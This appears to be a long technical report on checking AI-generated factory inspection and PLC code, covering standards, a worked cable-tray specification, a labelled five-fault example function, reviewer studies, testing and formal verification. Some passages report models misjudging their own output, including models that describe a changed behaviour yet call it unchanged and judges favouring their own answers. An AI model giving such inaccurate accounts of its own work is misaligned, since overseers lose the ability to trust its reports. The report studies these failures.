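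Updates also make it harder to keep a tool qualified. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) summarises the DO-330 rule that a tool stays qualified if its version, requirements and operating environment stay the same. Under the same rule, an impact analysis determines how much requalification a changed tool needs. A provider that replaces its hosted model every few months would trigger that analysis each time.

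Even if 99 of every 100 programs a model writes are correct, the factory installs only one of them and can't tell from the success rate whether that one is correct. The tray program is short, so checking it directly takes less work than qualifying the model and is more informative. The check has to be repeated whenever the model regenerates the code, even for a small edit, because the new version may differ in rules that nobody meant to change. Systems such as ADClaw write new code for every part, which leaves no time for this check, so a factory using one would have to trust the tool itself.

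Validas' *Tool Qualification for High Risk AI Applications* takes the opposite view, that ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 can already provide the required confidence in AI development tools. Validas sells tool qualification, but the draft of the next edition of IEC 61508 gives its position some support. In the version that EL-Sayed presented in 2024, the required confidence in a tool depends partly on where the user would catch its errors. For a code generator at the third of four levels of safety impact, the user needs confidence level 3 if no check catches the errors, but only level 1 if a check on the tool's direct output does. At level 1, the draft highly recommends only user documentation and a plan for using the tool. Following Validas would therefore involve much the same work as following Seres, since qualification becomes easy only when the output is thoroughly checked.

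That check depends on the specification. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) describes verification software that works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the code. In preliminary experiments, two models produced programs for one car module that compiled and met the non-functional rules, but the attempt to prove the programs functionally correct timed out. Such proofs were sensitive to the complexity of the module and the completeness of its specification.

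### Standards still in preparation

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Voting on the software part of the third edition closed on November 13, 2026, according to the IEC, and the new text has an annex of requirements for software tools. In *Standards Development*, the 61508 Association says it expects publication in early 2027. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* includes software used to develop a safety system and refers to separate ISO/IEC documents on AI.

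One of those documents, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is already available. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance without setting requirements, and one of the three uses it covers is AI that helps to design or develop safety functions. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. The scope of the first part includes using AI to design, develop and verify safety functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the German standards body DIN. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains examples and was still a committee draft when voting on it closed in April 2026.

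Much of the debate among the standards' writers concerns neural networks inside the safety system. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a mailing-list discussion from July 2025, one contributor reports that none of their acquaintances working on the third edition see how a deep neural network could meet its software requirements. The contributor says many of them were working on TS 22440, to describe how a critical system might safely contain such a network. Frozen inspection code avoids this problem because its rules are ordinary Python, but a trained perception step would bring it back. The EU's Machinery Regulation and AI Act may add legal duties.

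### How a reasonable instruction produces the wrong rule

Written requirements for industrial software are often poor. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the automation company ABB that turns such documents into control logic for process plants, and warns that the documents may be inexact, inconsistent and incomplete. One example requirement allows acid to flow into a reactor only when the level is above 20% and below 90%. It clearly specifies the limits, including what happens at exactly 90%, but not what should happen if the level sensor stops sending readings.

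With GPT-5, Spec2Control made 98.6% of the control-strategy connections correctly on ten such documents. As models get better at translating requirements into code, a larger share of the remaining errors will come from the requirements.

For the tray, an engineer might write: "Each tray must hold a cable 95 to 105 mm long, in the same colour as the connector." A model could reasonably answer with this:

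```python
def inspect(cables, connector):
    for cable in cables:
        if 95 <= cable.length_mm <= 105 and cable.colour == connector.colour:
            return "PASS", ""
    return "FAIL", "no cable of the right length and colour"
```

The code passes every good tray and fails any tray whose only cable is too short or the wrong colour. It also passes a tray with a correct cable and a spare one, because the engineer wrote "a cable" but meant "exactly one cable". A reviewer who compares the code with the instruction will find that they match.

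### A specification for the tray

A specification has to settle such points before the model writes any code. The one below assumes the cosmetic case and adds a third verdict, CANNOT DECIDE. Its camera and lighting figures are invented, and a real factory would take them from its own trials.

| Item | Requirement | Result if not met |
|---|---|---|
| Image | A complete image with this tray's number arrives within 1 second of the trigger | CANNOT DECIDE |
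| Camera | Lens 400 mm above the tray floor, pointing straight down; the 100 mm mark printed on the tray floor measures 99 to 101 mm | CANNOT DECIDE |
| Lighting | The white patch on the tray reads 180 to 220 on a scale of 0 to 255 | CANNOT DECIDE |
| Number of cables | Exactly one | FAIL, or CANNOT DECIDE if cables touch or cross |
| Length | 95.0 to 105.0 mm along the centre of the cable, including both limits, with no rounding before the comparison | FAIL |
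| Colour | Cable and connector are both red, both blue or both green | FAIL if the colours differ, CANNOT DECIDE if either is unknown |
| Anything else, including a program error | None | CANNOT DECIDE |

The printed mark reveals errors of scale. If a tray sits 10 mm too high, it is 390 mm from the lens instead of 400, and everything on it looks 2.6% longer, enough for a 93 mm cable to pass. The mark would then measure 102.6 mm, so the code would neither pass nor fail the cable. The same check reveals when a program uses the wrong number of pixels per millimetre.

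Rounding matters more than the choice between "at least 95" and "more than 95". If the perception step rounds to whole millimetres, a 94.6 mm cable is recorded as 95 mm and passes. The specification must also state whether its limits apply to the true length or the measured one. Here they apply to the measured length, so some cables just outside the tolerance will pass because of measurement error. For the heater's earth lead, the factory could narrow the accepted measured range to 96–104 mm and tolerate more false rejects.

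Some requirements depend on things the camera cannot see. The code can usually recognise two crossed cables by their shape, but a cable lying exactly on top of another looks like a single cable. If that happens often enough to matter, the factory needs another sensor, such as a scale under the tray.

### What happens when the code cannot decide

The PLC should send a tray on to shipping only when it receives an explicit PASS for that tray, and send every other tray to an operator. That way, a tray goes to an operator if the code crashes, the network connection is lost or the image is blank. The tray number in the specification also keeps the PLC from applying the last good tray's PASS to later trays if the camera stops working.

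The machinery has to follow the same principle. If a puff of air removes bad trays from the conveyor, a loss of air pressure lets them all through, even though the code correctly fails them. A safer layout sends trays to the operator by default and opens a gate to shipping only on a PASS. If the gate loses power, it stays closed.

This default adds work for the operator. If glare spoils 1% of images, 100 trays a day go to the operator, and checking them at 30 seconds each takes 50 minutes. The factory may decide it is cheaper to fix the glare. A long run of undecided trays should stop the line and alert a technician, because an operator with a growing pile will be tempted to pass trays without checking them properly.

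The safe default for moving machinery needs separate thought. Stopping is usually right for the pusher, but a stop halfway through a stroke could trap a hand, so the machine's risk assessment has to specify what happens after the stop.

### Who should approve the specification

The engineer who wrote "a cable" knows it means one cable and will probably read it that way every time. The same engineer is likely to choose sample images with one cable in each, so testing may not reveal the ambiguity either. Someone who has only the written specification is more likely to notice it.

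Process plants usually have such a reader because different companies write and implement the requirements. Koziolek and colleagues describe specialist contractors writing them and control engineers from another company implementing them. An engineer who finds a gap can ask about it. When a model does the implementing, nobody reads the requirements in this way unless the factory appoints someone to do so. Spec2Control brings in an engineer when the model has low confidence or meets an ambiguity, but this works only if the model detects the ambiguity, and it may not do so in the instruction about the cable, which looks clear.

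The approvers should include a quality engineer who knows what customers send back and an operator who knows how trays arrive at the station. Before they see any code, someone can describe a dozen awkward trays to them and ask for a verdict on each. Examples include a correct cable with a spare, a cable of exactly 105 mm, and a connector hidden by glare. If the approvers disagree with one another or with the written specification, the specification needs rewording. For the earth lead, the person from outside the project should do the same exercise and also check the limits against the current drawing of the heater.

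## Reviewing the generated code by hand

Once the approvers agree on the specification, a reviewer has to compare the generated code with it. The reviewer needs a method, because a program with serious faults can look sensible.

### A function with five faults

Suppose a model returns the function below for the tray. Another function has already checked the image, camera and lighting. `find_cables()` returns each cable with its length in pixels, measured along the centre, and raises an error if cables touch or cross. The image has 4.0 pixels per millimetre, so 380 pixels is 95 mm and 420 pixels is 105 mm.

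```
 1  def inspect(image):
 2      """Check cable count, length and colour."""
 3      try:
 4          cables = find_cables(image)
 5          if len(cables) == 0:
 6              return "FAIL", "no cable"
 7          length = cables[0].length
 8          if 380 <= length < 420:
 9              return "PASS", ""
10          return "FAIL", "cable length out of range"
11      except Exception:
12          return "PASS", ""
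```

The function passes a good tray and fails both an empty tray and one with a 93 mm cable. To find what is wrong with it, the reviewer lists the lines of code that implement each requirement in the specification.

| Requirement | Lines | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one cable | 5–6 | Only an empty tray fails; two cables get through |
| CANNOT DECIDE if cables touch or cross | 4, 11–12 | `find_cables()` raises an error, and line 12 turns it into a PASS |
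| Length 95.0 to 105.0 mm, including both limits | 7–10 | The limits are in pixels, and `< 420` fails a cable of exactly 105.0 mm |
| Cable and connector the same colour | None | The rule is missing |
| CANNOT DECIDE after a program error | 11–12 | The code returns PASS |

The reviewer then works in the other direction, from every `return` back to the requirement that permits it. The returns on lines 6 and 10 each have such a requirement. The specification allows a PASS only when a tray meets every requirement, but line 9 returns PASS after the code has checked only that there is a cable and that the first one has an acceptable length. Nothing in the specification permits the PASS on line 12. Working backwards also exposes behaviour that nobody asked for, such as a leftover test mode that passes everything, which a reviewer could miss by working only from the specification.

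The pixel limits cause no errors on the day of the review. But suppose a technician later refits the lens, changing the scale to 4.1 pixels per millimetre. The technician updates the scale setting, the printed mark measures 100 mm again, and the camera check passes. The function still compares lengths with 380 and 420 pixels, which now correspond to 92.7 and 102.4 mm, so a 93 mm cable passes and a good 103 mm cable fails. To catch this in advance, the reviewer has to open `find_cables()` and check the unit of every number.

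The missing colour rule is the hardest fault to see because there is no line to look at. The other four are visible in the code as `== 0`, a lone `<`, two unexplained numbers and a PASS after an error. A reviewer can read lines 1 to 12, find a purpose for each and still not notice that the rule is missing, especially because line 2 refers to a colour check. The omission is obvious in the table, where the colour rule's row has no line numbers.

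### How many faults reviewers find

Fingleton, Siavash and Moin (2026), in *Enhancing Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmented Generation for Software Testing*, cite earlier work in which human inspectors found an average of about 60% of defects. The rate varies widely. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development*, a 2020 study that included five avionics projects, reports that developers reviewing their own code at more than 700 lines an hour found 14% of the defects, while peer inspections at a little over 200 lines an hour found 68%. The peers read more slowly and had not written the code, so the effects of these two differences can't be separated.

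Kaufman and Murali (2026) ran the experiment closest to reviewing inspection rules, reported in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a condition that a language model had written to describe a correct result. Half the conditions were wrong. Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct conditions but only 49.0% of the wrong ones, and their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 either way. They took an average of 123 seconds to reject a wrong condition and 97 seconds to accept one.

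The results were most lopsided for a function that returned the elements two lists have in common, without repeats. Only 10% of participants noticed that the wrong condition kept repeats from the first list, while 92% recognised the correct condition.

Explanations in English did not improve results overall. Comments that left out part of the condition lowered accuracy compared with exact comments and raised confidence compared with no comment. A reviewer of the tray function therefore loses little by deleting line 2 before starting.

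Ten more programmers then worked through five of the functions while thinking aloud. People tended to judge conditions most accurately when they could compare them with the description clause by clause. When participants relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. The group is small, but the result favours tracing over reading for a general impression. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the conditions, and newer models would get more of them right, but that wouldn't make the remaining mistakes easier to see.

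### What changes when a model wrote the code

Reviewers seem to spend longer on code they believe a model wrote, without examining it more closely. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) gave 32 practitioners four Python files to review while an eye tracker followed their gaze. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool. Participants looked at a passage for up to 60% longer when it had this label. Their eye movements, which tend to be shorter in careful reading, stayed the same length.

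Participants with more trust in AI expected few logical errors and concentrated on style and readability. That would be a poor way to review the tray function, which is tidy but has five logical faults. Seven participants did compare the code with the prompt shown in the label, which is a rough form of tracing.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code under different labels. They gave higher ratings when the author was labelled a principal engineer instead of a junior one, but disclosing that the author had used AI changed neither the ratings nor the number of comments. Almost all of these engineers used AI to write code themselves, so other groups may react differently. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone,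 Camporese and colleagues, 2026), 111 students and 14 professionals were told that a person had written one of two security fixes. They tended to switch to that fix, although models had written both.

These experiments measured attention and opinion, so they don't show whether people miss more faults in model-written code. They are still a reason for a factory to leave the author's name and job title off the review form.

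### Twice the output, no more reverts

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked for doubled output with AI. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague would normally review. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The study's main estimate is that each developer's own use of AI accounts for a rise of about 1.5 times. It could not determine how much of the remaining increase came from AI.

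The number of human reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of changes, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a person's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% of changes to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

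Yet the share of changes that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that some defects never lead to a revert and that a growing volume of changes dilutes the share of reverts.

Reverts are even weaker evidence for inspection code, because somebody has to notice a fault before undoing the change that caused it. If the tray function goes live without its colour rule, nothing crashes, and the first sign may be a customer's complaint a month later. Undoing the change at that point would leave the line with no inspection program, so the engineer will probably add the missing rule in a new change, which doesn't count as a revert.

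Review has also become thinner outside this company, including for changes made without AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. It found that by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for changes made with AI and to 46% for other changes.

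### Whether anyone has to read the code

In July 2026 Robert C. Martin, who wrote the programming guide *Clean Code*, announced that his strategy was to "not read any of the code written by my agents". He argued that this was the only way to benefit from the agents' productivity, and instead surrounded them with tests, quality metrics and other constraints. *The End of Code Review* (2026) also argues that coding agents make human code review obsolete. It cites Microsoft research which found that reviews rarely catch deep logic errors and are more useful for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable.

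In *Releasing AI-generated software*, Seemann (2026) replies to Martin and notes that Martin has since "walked back" the use of this set-up. Seemann first asked how anyone could know that unread code is correct, but then concedes that reading never guaranteed correctness either. Seemann sees no inherent barrier to a release process run entirely by models, which would only have to do better than people. The remaining objection is about responsibility. Seemann imagines a developer telling a court that the LLM wrote the bug, and the judge answering, "I can't send an LLM to prison, but I *can* sentence you."

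The evidence supports Martin and Seemann on one point, since reviewers who accept half of the wrong conditions they are shown are a poor safeguard on their own. But Martin argues against reading the code because there is too much of it, and the tray function takes less than four minutes to read at 200 lines an hour. Tracing it at a tenth of that speed takes 36 minutes. The factory does this once for a program that may inspect 10,000 trays a day for years.

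Tests can also have the same omissions as the code. Seemann points out that the most common mistake in test-driven development is failing to write a necessary test, and an engineer who forgets the colour rule may well forget to test for it. Reading the code against an independently approved specification can catch that omission. But Martin's approach is more persuasive for the thousands of lines that `find_cables()` may depend on, and there the factory will have to rely mostly on testing.

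### Review by a second model

Models have become good at finding bugs in other people's code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The best model, Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its top five comments, compared with 47.7% for the earlier Opus 4.6. The sample was chosen so that human reviewers had caught about half of the bugs before the change went in. Together, the reviewers and Opus 5 caught 82.1%.

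Models did worse on large changes, on a company's private code and on bugs that weren't visible in the change itself. The pixel limits in the tray function are the last kind of bug, because line 8 looks wrong only to someone who knows what `find_cables()` returns and that the scale can change.

Listing possible bugs for a person to consider is easier for a model than deciding whether to accept or reject a program. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 code changes that had all passed a standard set of tests, although 55 were wrong. At every effort setting, each model accepted at least 45% of the wrong ones. Two of the three authors work for a company that makes a tool built around such reviews, so the result is against their commercial interest. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models review programs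 based on mistaken assumptions, alongside correct versions. The lenient reviewers accepted 77–95% of the wrong programs, and the strict ones, which included GPT-6 Astra, rejected 41–58% of the correct ones.

A reviewing model probably does better when it knows exactly what the program must do. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes in Shen and colleagues' study, the written request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. The tray function is short and its specification is detailed, so a second model given both would probably notice that the colour rule is missing. Without the specification, it might not know that colour matters.

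Asking a model to review its own work is not a reliable safeguard. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) asked models to update old Python code and then say whether its behaviour had changed. The models caught about 68% of the unintended changes. Some correctly described how division differs between the two versions of Python, then said the behaviour was unchanged. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites earlier research in which models acting as judges preferred their own output, a bias that was harmful when they had got the answer wrong.

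Having a different model review the code can improve it or make it worse. In Xiang, Zhang and colleagues' *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), the reviewing model could rewrite the draft but not run it. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed programs by GPT-5.5, the share that worked rose from 71.6% to 89.7%. With the roles reversed, it fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, because the reviewer repaired 3 programs and broke 13. A factory should therefore ask the second model only to list discrepancies, and a person should consider them before anyone changes the code.

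Two models can also make the same mistake, as people do. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs often failed on the same inputs, partly because the programmers had read an ambiguous specification in the same way. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) revisited the question with 23 models. The same few families of bugs kept reappearing, and most of the errors traced back to weaknesses in the specification.

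Suppose a model leaves 100 faults across many programs, and a human reviewer and a second model each miss 30 of them. If their misses are unrelated, about 9 faults get past both. But if 20 of the faults come from wording that everyone misreads, such as "a cable" where "exactly one cable" was meant, both reviewers miss all 20, along with about one of the rest. Adding a third model would hardly reduce that number, but clarifying the wording would.

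The human reviewer should finish the trace before seeing the model's list. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews drew expert developers' attention to more minor issues but did not help them find more serious ones or save time.

### What the reviewer signs

A reviewer's signature should attest to work that somebody else can check, rather than to a belief that the code is correct, because Kaufman and Murali's participants were about equally confident when right and when wrong. For the tray, the signer states that they traced a named version of the specification to this exact file and every `return` back to a requirement, and attaches the table. The signer also lists what they did not examine, which might include the inside of `find_cables()`. Silent approvals, which became more common at He and colleagues' company, would then be impossible because the form's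 table would be empty.

The signer has to understand both Python and trays. *The Control Engineering Skills That Matter More as AI Capabilities Expand* (Brooks-Zak, 2026) argues that control engineers' process knowledge and judgment become more critical as AI does more of the programming. A programmer might understand what `< 420` does without knowing that customers accept a cable of exactly 105 mm. A quality engineer might know the tolerance but not recognise what `except Exception` catches. If nobody has both kinds of knowledge, two people can do the trace together and both sign. Neither should have prompted the model.

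Job titles are a poor guide to who can review code accurately. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience or expertise in Python predicted accuracy. A factory can test candidates by giving them a function with known faults, like the one above, and counting how many they find. It can also occasionally slip such a function into the normal queue to see whether approved reviewers still catch the faults when they are busy.

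The rules should be in their own file, separate from the image-processing code and short enough to trace in one session. Reviewers should read that file first. *First Come First Served* (2022) planted two defects in a review task and found that participants were less likely to spot one of them when its file came last, while the position of the other made no clear difference. Regenerating the file means repeating the trace, so it saves time to have the model change only the relevant lines and to confirm with a file comparison that the rest is unchanged.

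Each reviewer's workload also needs a limit. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 code reviewers, 77.8% reported having more changes to review since AI-written ones became common. A reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour for two hours a day can review 400 lines. If the engineers' models produce 1,000 lines a day, the other 600 have to wait or go to another qualified reviewer. When a new product is due to start, the easiest way to clear the queue is to sign off on code without reading it, so the plant manager has to agree to the delay in advance.

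## Testing the code before it runs on the line

A reviewer who checks the tray function against its specification will probably find the missing colour rule, but can't tell by reading how well `find_cables()` measures a cable partly in shadow. Someone has to run the code to find out. Each test needs a test oracle, which is the source of the correct answer that the result is judged against. For a tray with two cables, the oracle is the line of the specification that requires exactly one cable.

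### Five ways to test the tray function

The function with five faults passes the most obvious tests, which use a good tray, an empty tray and a short cable. Other kinds of test expose all five. Many of these tests need no photographs, because the tester can replace `find_cables()` with a stand-in that returns whatever cables the test requires.

A boundary test uses values at a limit and just beyond it. For cable length, the tester tries 94.9, 95.0, 105.0 and 105.1 mm and expects FAIL, PASS, PASS and FAIL. The function gets three right but fails the 105.0 mm cable because line 8 uses `< 420`. Testing the count with zero, one and two cables exposes another fault, since the function returns PASS for two good cables.

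Boundary tests can also reveal a gap in the specification. Suppose someone corrects the function to convert pixels to millimetres, at a scale of 4.1 pixels per millimetre. A cable of exactly 105 mm is 430.5 pixels long. Python can't store 4.1 exactly, so it calculates 430.5 ÷ 4.1 as 105.00000000000001, and the cable fails. This would hardly matter on a line where readings scatter by half a millimetre, but somebody still has to decide whether the code or the test is wrong. The specification could settle it by allowing a margin of 0.001 mm.

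In a property-based test, the tester states something that must hold for every tray, and a program generates trays that might violate it:

```python
for tray in random_trays(1000):
    verdict, reason = inspect(tray.image)
    if tray.cable_colour != tray.connector_colour:
        assert verdict != "PASS"
```

The last line stops the test with an error if a mismatched tray passes. Suppose each random tray holds one cable of 90 to 110 mm, and the cable and connector are each red, blue or green. Two thirds of the trays are mismatched, and about half of those have an acceptable length, so roughly one tray in three exposes the missing colour rule.

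Random trays are worse at finding the faulty comparison in line 8. If lengths come in tenths of a millimetre, 100 random trays have only a 39% chance of including a length of exactly 105.0 mm. But the rules take so few inputs that the tester can try every combination. With lengths from 0 to 200 mm and four possible colours, including "unknown", each for the cable and the connector, there are 32,016 possible trays with one cable. A laptop can check them all in about a second.

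A metamorphic test compares two runs of the code, so the tester doesn't need to know the right verdict for either. The tester takes an image of a tray, brightens it by 5% and expects the same verdict. A white patch that read 200 now reads 210, still within the permitted 180 to 220. If the tester brightens the image by 15% instead, the patch reads 230 and the expected verdict is CANNOT DECIDE. The cable in the image should be well inside the length limits, since a small measurement error can change the verdict on a cable of 104.9 mm. Brightening a stored image doesn't reproduce the reflections from a real lamp, so the test is worth repeating at the station with the lamp turned up.

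A similar test catches the pixel limits, which the earlier tests miss. The tester enlarges the image of a 103 mm cable by 2.5%, changes the scale setting from 4.0 to 4.1 pixels per millimetre to match, and again expects the same verdict. The function passes the original image, in which the cable is 412 pixels long, but fails the enlarged one, in which it is about 422. A program that passed every tray would satisfy both metamorphic tests, so the tester also needs tests with known answers.

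Fault injection means deliberately making something the code depends on fail. The tester makes the stand-in for `find_cables()` raise an error, as the real one does for crossed cables. The tester expects the function under test to return CANNOT DECIDE, but it returns PASS. At the station, someone can unplug the camera while a known bad tray approaches and watch where the tray goes. If it goes to shipping, the PLC may be reusing the last good tray's verdict.

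Mutation testing checks the tests by breaking the code. Once someone has corrected the function, the tester makes copies that each contain one deliberate fault, such as an upper limit of 106 mm or a deleted colour rule, and runs all the tests on every copy. At least one test should fail for each copy. If the copy without the colour rule passes them all, the tests include no tray with mismatched colours. A few copies pass harmlessly because the change doesn't affect the result. For example, replacing `len(cables) == 0` with `len(cables) < 1` makes no difference, since a list can't have fewer than zero items.

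Mutation testing can't find a rule that is missing from both the code and the tests, because there is no code for it to alter. Every row of the specification should therefore have at least one test that fails if the program gets that row wrong.

### What a proof about the PLC program covers

Tests usually sample the possible inputs, while formal verification uses mathematics to show that a stated property holds for all of them. It is hard to apply to code whose input is an image with millions of pixels, but it suits the PLC program that acts on the verdict. A PLC reads its inputs, runs its program once and sets its outputs, then repeats this cycle, typically every 1 to 100 milliseconds. For the tray line, a useful property to verify is that the gate to shipping is open only when the PLC has a PASS for the tray at the gate.

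*ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes a tool that can prove such a property for every future cycle, using a method called k-induction. The tool first checks that no violation can occur in the first *k* cycles. It then checks that *k* cycles in a row without a violation are always followed by another cycle without one. If both checks succeed, no violation can ever occur. If the property can fail, the tool can search for a sequence of inputs that makes it fail. On the tray line, that might be a second tray arriving before the gate has closed behind the first.

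The tool gave the expected verdict on all 18 programs in its evaluation, but one of them shows that a verdict is useful only if the property being checked is right. The program starts motor A, waits for a timer, then switches A off and B on. The tool proved that the two motors never run together. In 118 milliseconds, it also found a violation of a second property, that B never runs while A is off. Dantas and colleagues call this violation a real safety defect. Together, though, the two properties forbid B from ever running, so an engineer who changed the program to satisfy both would have a machine whose second motor never starts. Since the program is supposed to end with B running alone, the mistake is probably in the second property.

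A proof can also succeed because the tool's model of the program is wrong. An earlier version of the tool left out the timer in a traffic-light program, so the orange light was always off in its model. Every safety property then held, and the tool reported "safe" even though the model didn't match how the lights really behave. Mutation testing also helps catch this kind of error, because the proof should fail when someone breaks the program on purpose.

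Even a sound proof applies only to a model of the controller. ESBMC-PLC+ treats the program as a single task and counts time in cycles, so an engineer has to enter a 100-millisecond delay as ten cycles, assuming each takes 10 milliseconds. If the real cycle is slower, the real delay is longer than the one in the proof. The tool also relies on a compiler and on its own descriptions of timers and counters, and nobody has formally proved that these are correct.

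The controller's arithmetic may also differ from the model's. The same team's *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) deals with cheap controllers whose whole numbers can't exceed 32,767. If such a controller multiplied a cable length of 400 pixels by 100, it would get −25,536 instead of 40,000. When the researchers checked 123 real programs for such overflows, they got 54 alarms. All were false, because each depended on sensor readings that the hardware can't produce. Limiting the inputs to realistic values removed all 54.

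Choosing which property to check may be the hardest part. *A Benchmark Suite and Ground-Truth Methodology for Formal Verification of IEC 61131-3* (2026) presents 50 verification tasks with 83 program variants, some of them from two public collections that pair normal control programs with sabotaged copies. The saboteurs had left the valve logic alone and added a loop that never ends, so every sabotaged program would have passed the obvious check, that the valves never open in a dangerous combination. Checking that every cycle finishes separates the two groups. On the tray line, a PLC program that froze with the gate open could let bad trays through without violating the gate property in any completed cycle.

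The verifier accepted 45 of the 83 variants. It returned the recorded verdict on 43 and no result on the other two. The remaining 38 did not run, mostly because they were in a format the verifier doesn't read. When the researchers converted some of the timer and counter programs, the expected verdicts no longer held, because a standard timer doesn't behave exactly the same way in every tool.

A proof about the PLC does not establish that the camera was right. The PASS signal is just another input to the PLC, so the gate will open as designed even when the inspection code has passed a defective tray.

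### Running the program against a simulated plant

A program can also fail because the machinery takes time to respond. Suppose the gate has just let a good tray through and a bad one is next. The PLC program signals the gate to close, waits 0.3 seconds and releases the bad tray. If the gate takes 0.4 seconds on a cold morning, the bad tray goes to shipping. The program should release the tray only after a sensor confirms that the gate has closed.

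*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests for mistakes like this by running each program against a simulated plant. After every cycle, the simulator moves the devices and workpieces and sends the resulting sensor readings back to the program. The 100 tasks each have several variants, with different starting positions, response times or other conditions, for a total of 473 cases. A case succeeds if the plant reaches the required state by the deadline, in the right order. The simulator separately records whether the program broke a safety constraint.

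Six language models each wrote three programs per task, giving 1,419 cases per model. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84.0% of the easy cases, which involve one basic function, and 84.1% of the medium ones, which link several functions in one job. It succeeded in only 24.5% of the hard cases, in which independent jobs share equipment. The tray gate would probably count as easy or medium, where GPT-5.5 still failed in about one case in six.

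Every program went through an automatic check before the simulation. The last column below shows the share of accepted cases in which the program then failed its task, broke a safety constraint or did both.

| Model | Success in all cases | Cases accepted by the check | Accepted cases that went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.7% | 1,393 | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.2% | 1,170 | 30.7% |
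| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.4% | 1,028 | 33.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.2% | 1,299 | 49.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 38.3% | 924 | 46.9% |
| GPT-4o | 2.2% | 219 | 87.7% |

For GPT-5.5, 520 of the 1,393 accepted cases went wrong. The program failed to complete the task in 504 cases and broke a safety constraint in 231, and 215 cases had both failures. In the other 16 unsafe cases, the program completed the task, so a test that checked only the final result would have passed it.

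The check behind the 37.3% was slight, so the figure doesn't show how often bad code gets past serious testing. The check confirmed that the program had the right format, used supported instructions and declared its input and output signals correctly, but it did not compile the code with an outside compiler. The models also worked without tools, and each had a single attempt with no feedback, whereas an engineer would normally let a model run its code and correct it.

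The results will also date quickly. GPT-4o, from August 2024, succeeded in 2% of cases, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, in 63%. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was not in the comparison. A further limitation is that Kim and colleagues have not compared the simulated machines' responses with measurements from real equipment.

Adding tools did not clearly help in this study. The researchers adapted four published systems that give a model compilers, formal checks or repair loops, and ran each with GPT-5.5. AutoPLC succeeded in 63.0% of cases and the other three in 53% to 58%, compared with 61.1% for a matching run of GPT-5.5 alone. These differences could be due to chance. The systems also had limited budgets, and formal checking in one of them, Agents4PLC, timed out on 69 of the 100 tasks.

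### When the code and its tests share a mistake

Agents4PLC has a model write both the program and the properties for checking it. In one easy PLCWorld task, a gripper had to release a workpiece onto a receiver, and a signal called X22 confirmed that the receiver had the workpiece. The model's program treated X22 as a sign that the receiver was ready and waited for it before opening the gripper. The receiver could not confirm a workpiece that the gripper was still holding, so the gripper stayed shut for all 1,600 cycles under each of the three test conditions.

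The program had nevertheless passed its own checks. The properties also required X22 before the gripper opened, so the formal verifier correctly found that the program satisfied them. The fault appeared only in the simulated plant, which calculated X22 from the workpiece's position.

Agents4PLC generates its properties from the task requirements, without access to the code. That separation did not help here, presumably because the same model misinterpreted the same sentence in the same way when generating both the code and the properties. A factory that asks for tests in a new chat gets about the same protection.

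Kim and colleagues don't estimate how common this is. In their results, 11 Agents4PLC programs passed all their checks. It appears that ten of these then succeeded in every case and that all three failures came from the gripper program. That is a good record, but the checks may have finished mainly on the simpler tasks.

On the tray line, a model that interprets "a cable" as "at least one cable" may well write a test for a tray with a spare cable and set the expected verdict to PASS, matching its code. Every test then succeeds, and a high mutation score would only show that the tests check the wrong rule thoroughly.

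### A gate that cancels old test results

Test results apply only to the version of the code that was tested. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA that enforces this rule for PLC programs. A model writes the program, reviews it against the requirements, compiles it and runs it with simulated inputs. The system accepts the program only if its logs confirm that the current version passed every check. Any edit, however small it looks, cancels all earlier results. The system allows two repair attempts per check and reports the task as incomplete if the program still doesn't pass.

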